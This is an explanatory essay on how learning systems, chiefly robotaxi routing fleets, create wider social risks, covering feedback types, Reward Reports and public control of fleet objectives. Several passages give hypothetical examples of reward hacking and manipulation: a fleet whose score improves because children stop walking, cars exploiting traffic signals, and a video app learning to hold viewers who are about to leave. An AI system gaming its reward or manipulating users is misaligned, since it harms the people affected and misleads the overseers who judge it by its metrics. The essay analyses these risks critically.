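Andrus and colleagues also argue that three fields of AI research each concentrate on one kind of risk. AI safety researchers worry about extinction, so they forecast what future systems will be able to do and try to align those systems' objectives with human intentions. Fair machine learning researchers worry about inequality and compare how a system treats different groups. Researchers in what the paper calls "human-in-the-loop autonomy", the study of robots and infrastructure that have to work around people, worry mainly about accidents. They predict human behaviour and try to prove that a machine will stay within safe limits.

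The robotaxi fleet could pass fairness and safety tests without anyone asking why 300 cars are on the street. A fairness researcher might test whether the cars detect children as reliably as adults, and a robotics researcher might test whether a car can stop when a child runs into the road.

Even within human-in-the-loop autonomy, researchers who study merging use models of one car and one person, while those who study whole-traffic effects treat these effects mostly as an engineering problem. Andrus and colleagues sketch a lane change that would combine the two approaches. The car makes an assertive plan based on how people are likely to react, a safety check takes over if they react differently, and a higher-level planner triggers the lane change only if it should help traffic as a whole.

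The split is real but has narrowed. Sadigh's merging planner modelled a single human, and in the *URB* routing benchmark autonomous vehicles drive exactly like human-driven ones. But when wave-smoothing cars were trained for Interstate 24, each car's reward depended on the fuel use of 24 cars behind it. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of experts, treats balancing a vehicle's benefits against those of nearby traffic and of the whole network as a single capability. The description of AI safety also seems too narrow. The example of a simulated car that learned to wait on a ramp for ever came from AI safety research, and the only risk was that its passengers would be late.

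### Three kinds of feedback

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on policy for reinforcement learning, distinguishes three kinds of feedback. These help explain how a harmless short cut grows into a problem, which asking what a model leaves out doesn't show.

Control feedback is the repeated choice of actions in response to observations:

$$a_t=\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

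Here $o_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $\pi_\theta$ is its policy, a rule with adjustable settings $\theta$. An ordinary thermostat that turns on the furnace when the room gets cold uses only control feedback.

With behavioural feedback, the system also changes $\theta$ according to the rewards its past actions earned. For example, a smart thermostat might learn to turn the furnace on earlier.

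Exo-feedback occurs when a deployed system changes the world around it, and those changes then alter the conditions the system works in. If smart thermostats become common, they may change people's idea of a comfortable home and a whole region's demand for electricity.

On the school street, a robotaxi uses control feedback when it brakes for a child. Behavioural feedback occurs when the routing software records quick trips and sends more cars. Exo-feedback occurs when parents start driving and when other drivers fill the space that the robotaxis left on the main road.

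Engineers can test braking on a closed track and learning in a simulator, but exo-feedback is much harder to test before deployment because it depends on what people decide to do over months. The routing simulations in Ingolstadt, for example, kept the number of trips fixed, so no simulated parent could decide to start driving.

### Four design choices

Gilbert and colleagues then link four choices in the design of a learning system to four risks.

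| Choice | Risk | On the school street |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon: how far the system plans | Inappropriate flow: information passes between people or organisations that shouldn't share it | To plan around the school run, the company collects data on when and where children walk |
| Rewards: what counts as success | Reward hacking: the system scores well without doing what its designers wanted | Waiting times fall because children stop walking |
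| Information: what the system can observe and do | Regulatory capture: public bodies adapt the road to suit the company's model | The city replaces a crossing guard whose signals the cars can't read |
| Multiple agents: how systems learn alongside one another | Goodhart's law: a measure loses its value once others adapt to it | The city counts cars outside the school, so fleets move one street over |

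A longer planning horizon can help when a reward is local in time, but it can also create problems. A car with too short a horizon may learn to brake hard just before a stop sign, which makes the drivers around it react defensively. If the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a busy junction miles ahead, which may anger the drivers behind it.

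Designers can detect reward hacking by removing one term of the reward at a time and seeing how the behaviour changes. The white paper also recommends measuring behaviour that the reward does not include. For example, counting the children who walk to school would show that the improvement in the table above is false.

The information choice has the clearest driving example. At a four-way stop, people work out who goes first through glances, hand gestures, horns and shared habits. A designer could make training far easier by letting the car consider only its distance from other vehicles. One such car is a nuisance, but if a fleet of them fills a city, people who communicate by gesture get no response, and everyone has to behave in ways the cars can detect. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that "roads are being privatized". They quote Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai,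 who suggested that developers work with governments to ask people to be "lawful and considerate".

This example is hypothetical, and recent events only partly support it. The robotaxis in Austin that did not move when officers waved them on fit the pattern. But Waymo later recalled its software over problems at junctions where officers direct traffic, so the company had to adapt to the gestures. An ignored pedestrian has much less influence over a company than a police officer does.

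The white paper uses an example from finance to warn about systems that learn alongside one another. In 2010, trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that they briefly erased a trillion dollars in market value before regulators could intervene. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to show in advance that any spillover, such as congestion, will stay below a set limit.

Pairing each choice with a single risk oversimplifies how the risks arise. The short cut past the school could come from a narrow reward, a short horizon or missing information about pedestrians, and changing any of these might prevent it. "Regulatory capture" normally means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees, which is a different problem from a city rebuilding a crossing. The table is more useful to designers as a set of questions than as a theory of what causes each risk.

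Gilbert and colleagues see similar risks in recommender systems and power grids. A video app that earns reward for viewing time could learn to recognise when people are about to leave and keep them watching, without showing them anything they value. In South Australia in 2016, bad weather and falling wind output led the electricity system to draw more power automatically from neighbouring Victoria. This overloaded the link between the two states, and South Australia's whole grid failed. Grid designers have two advantages over road designers, however. Physics mostly determines where electricity flows, and people broadly agree on what a grid is for, but not on what a side street is for.

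### Sorting the technical from the political

Sociotechnical specification is meant for such disagreements. Gilbert (2022), in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises a paper written with Snoswell, Dennis, McAllister and Wu. They define the term as deliberating about the design of vehicle fleets in light of the politics and economics of the places where they run. Developers sort each issue into one of three groups:

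- Technical issues only need someone to implement a solution. Stopping for a child on the crossing is one.
- Sociotechnical issues involve something a fleet could control, but someone first has to explain or justify that control. The number of robotaxis that use the school street is an example.
- Social issues have no clear definition because people have not reached a consensus. Whether a street outside a school should carry through traffic at all belongs here.

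This sorting would stop an engineer from treating the whole problem as a matter of tuning, but it does not settle who does the sorting. A company that classed the number of cars as a technical issue could optimise it, and residents might never learn that there had been a choice. Gilbert hopes that other groups will use the categories to press their own interests, but they can only do this if the company tells them what it is deciding.

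Gilbert's doctoral thesis, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021), goes further and proposes simple measures that designers could start using. For an open-air market that robotaxis drive through, the short-term measure is how many shops the average pedestrian visits, and the long-term measure is how many people still find the market worth visiting. Adding a long-term measure would also fix the misleading score on the school street, because it would count the children who have stopped walking there.

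Gilbert recommends routes that minimise the time vehicles spend in residential areas with signs such as "children at play". Suppose a short cut saves 40 seconds but passes through such an area for 30 seconds. The fleet will avoid it only if the reward function counts each second there as more than about 2.3 seconds of ordinary travel time. An engineer can calculate that threshold but can't measure how heavily time in the area should count. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) describes measuring such impacts as a moral and political question as much as a technical one. Gilbert's recommendation could also push the cars onto a similar street whose residents never asked for a sign.

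According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), designers should derive a vehicle's specified behaviour explicitly from stakeholders' needs and be able to change it when those needs shift. This would let an auditor trace a rule back to the people who wanted it, but it would not resolve a conflict between passengers who want the short cut and parents who don't.

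### Writing the objective down

A Reward Report is a document that records what a system optimises and why. Its developers update it as the system and its surroundings change. Developers already use "model cards" to describe a trained model's recommended uses and performance. A Reward Report covers the objective itself, including alternatives the designers rejected. It has six sections, shown here with invented entries for the robotaxi fleet.

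| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Routing software, in use since September; contact for complaints |
| Optimization intent | Short passenger trips; may concentrate traffic on side streets |
| Institutional interface | Schools, residents and the city's transport department |
| Implementation | The reward contains no term for people on foot |
| Evaluation | Simulated with a fixed number of trips, so parents' reactions are unknown |
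| System maintenance | Review if more than 50 fleet cars an hour pass any school |

Such a record, built up over successive reports, would help a court assign responsibility. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a fleet that learns to exploit the traffic signals in a residential neighbourhood and disrupts everyone else's driving. The fault could lie with designers who didn't record the behaviour, with city planners who approved the fleet despite a warning, or with managers who hid the warning.

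Neither vehicle developers nor regulators appear to have adopted Reward Reports or sociotechnical specification. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the first example reports themselves, on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. According to the Reward Reports website, which is open to contributions, many questions remain about where the framework applies. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, explains that the burden of documentation "falls on the public" because companies are largely unregulated. But volunteers can't fill in the most important sections of a report on a robotaxi company that keeps its reward function secret.

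The white paper expressed hope that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would refer to Reward Reports in its framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *Manage*, part of the guidance that accompanies the framework, tells organisations to consider whether an AI system is the right solution at all, much as a team would to avoid the solutionism trap. However, this advice is general and does not require anyone to disclose an objective.

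Companies also have a legal reason to disclose less. Negligence is easier to prove if the company could have foreseen the harm, and Gilbert and colleagues say that Reward Reports would make harms more foreseeable, which they consider a benefit. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against writing down that its cars could fill a street outside a school with traffic. Voluntary reports will probably come mostly from developers with little to lose from disclosure, so a regulator that wants useful reports would have to require them.

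### Who should set the objective?

The main objection to widening the reward is that even an honest report leaves the decision with the company, and the residents have no vote on it. Once the reward includes children's time, someone has to decide how much weight to give it. In the school example, the choice between a weight of one and three determines whether 300 cars use the street.

A human driver makes such choices too, but only for one car. In the thesis, Gilbert argues that a fleet of autonomous vehicles is more like a stop sign than a driver, because it changes how everyone else uses the road. Gilbert cites simulations in which autonomous vehicles could control the flow through a highway bottleneck once they made up 10% of traffic.

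A company with that much influence could use a broad reward to pursue almost any social goal. One measure in the thesis counts the households that would find it worth travelling to a shop with good food when worse food is easier to reach. Gilbert accepts that a fleet could raise this score by making unhealthy food very hard to reach, and that people might find this paternalistic, but would not abandon the idea. In a similar case, where routing affects which local businesses get customers, Gilbert replies that if people don't settle the trade-off collectively, it will be settled arbitrarily or privately.

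A narrow reward is not neutral, because a fleet that counts only its passengers gives the children's time a weight of zero. But this is an argument for a public decision about what the reward should cover, and a company that widens its own reward is still deciding privately. Gilbert and colleagues warn in the white paper that if developers worked out the right reward for a city through routing and pricing, they would take over a central task of politics, deciding what counts as a good outcome.

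The public could decide in several ways without changing the reward function. The simplest is to close the school street to through traffic from eight to nine. This rule applies to human drivers too, parents can understand it, and residents can challenge it at a council meeting. But it is blunt, and the cars may move to the next street. Software can redirect a fleet overnight, and the council may then take months to respond.

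A price is more flexible, but the city still has to decide what a child's time is worth. Each robotaxi makes the children wait 20 seconds in total, so if their time is valued the same as a passenger's, a marginal-cost toll would equal the value of 20 seconds of a passenger's time. The short cut saves 40 seconds, so every car would still take it and pay the toll. To keep the cars away, the city would have to value a child's minute at more than twice a passenger's.

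A city could also limit the fleet, for example to 50 cars an hour on the school street. If waiting falls in proportion, the children would wait about 17 minutes in total instead of 100, though human drivers might start using the street in place of the fleet's cars. Gilbert suggests that cities certify companies that act in the public interest and agree with them where their fleets may run. Alternatively, he suggests that states invite public comment on how to measure performance. The white paper proposes treating a large enough fleet as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on fair terms, with an outside body to set or oversee its performance.

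Public ownership would be the most far-reaching option. Gilbert expects that fleets will have to become public utilities or answer to public officials. A public operator would face the same choice between passengers and children, and officials might favour the passengers because they can vote, but residents could demand the records and vote the officials out. Courts might also place public duties on a private fleet. The white paper describes a proposal by the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to hold some private AI systems to the constitutional limits that bind governments. One test is whether a system performs a function that traditionally only the government performed. A company that ran a city's traffic lights might meet this test, but one that only carried passengers probably would not.

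This strengthens the case for keeping the vehicle's own objective fairly narrow. Outsiders can check more easily whether a car obeys a rule than whether it has weighed everyone's interests correctly, and a company with a broad reward could explain almost any bad trip as a benefit to somebody else. Broad objectives are also hard to get right. In Ingolstadt, increasing the weight on other people's delays eventually made traffic worse, and Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because their software wrongly predicted that the cars were in the buses' way.

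A fleet could instead keep a narrow reward and accept limits that the public sets:

$$\max\sum_i r_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad n_k\le N_k\text{ for every street }k$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for trip $i$, $n_k$ is the number of fleet cars that use street $k$ in an hour, and $N_k$ is the city's limit. The company doesn't have to decide what a child's time is worth, and residents can see $N_k$ and campaign to change it.

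Limits like these suit decisions about which streets carry traffic, where there is time to debate and the same people are affected every day. They work badly for merging or taking a gap in traffic, because no council can write a rule for every half-second of delay. In those situations, the vehicle's own reward function needs to give some weight to other people. A regulator could set a minimum weight for every manufacturer, so that those whose cars give way more often don't lose customers to those whose cars drive more aggressively.

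The city would also have to find out that 300 cars had moved to the school street. City staff rarely have detailed data about robotaxi fleets, so parents at the school gate might well notice first. Companies could report any sharp rise in their traffic on a residential street without revealing their reward functions. The city could then act on the report before anyone had agreed on how to value a child's minute.
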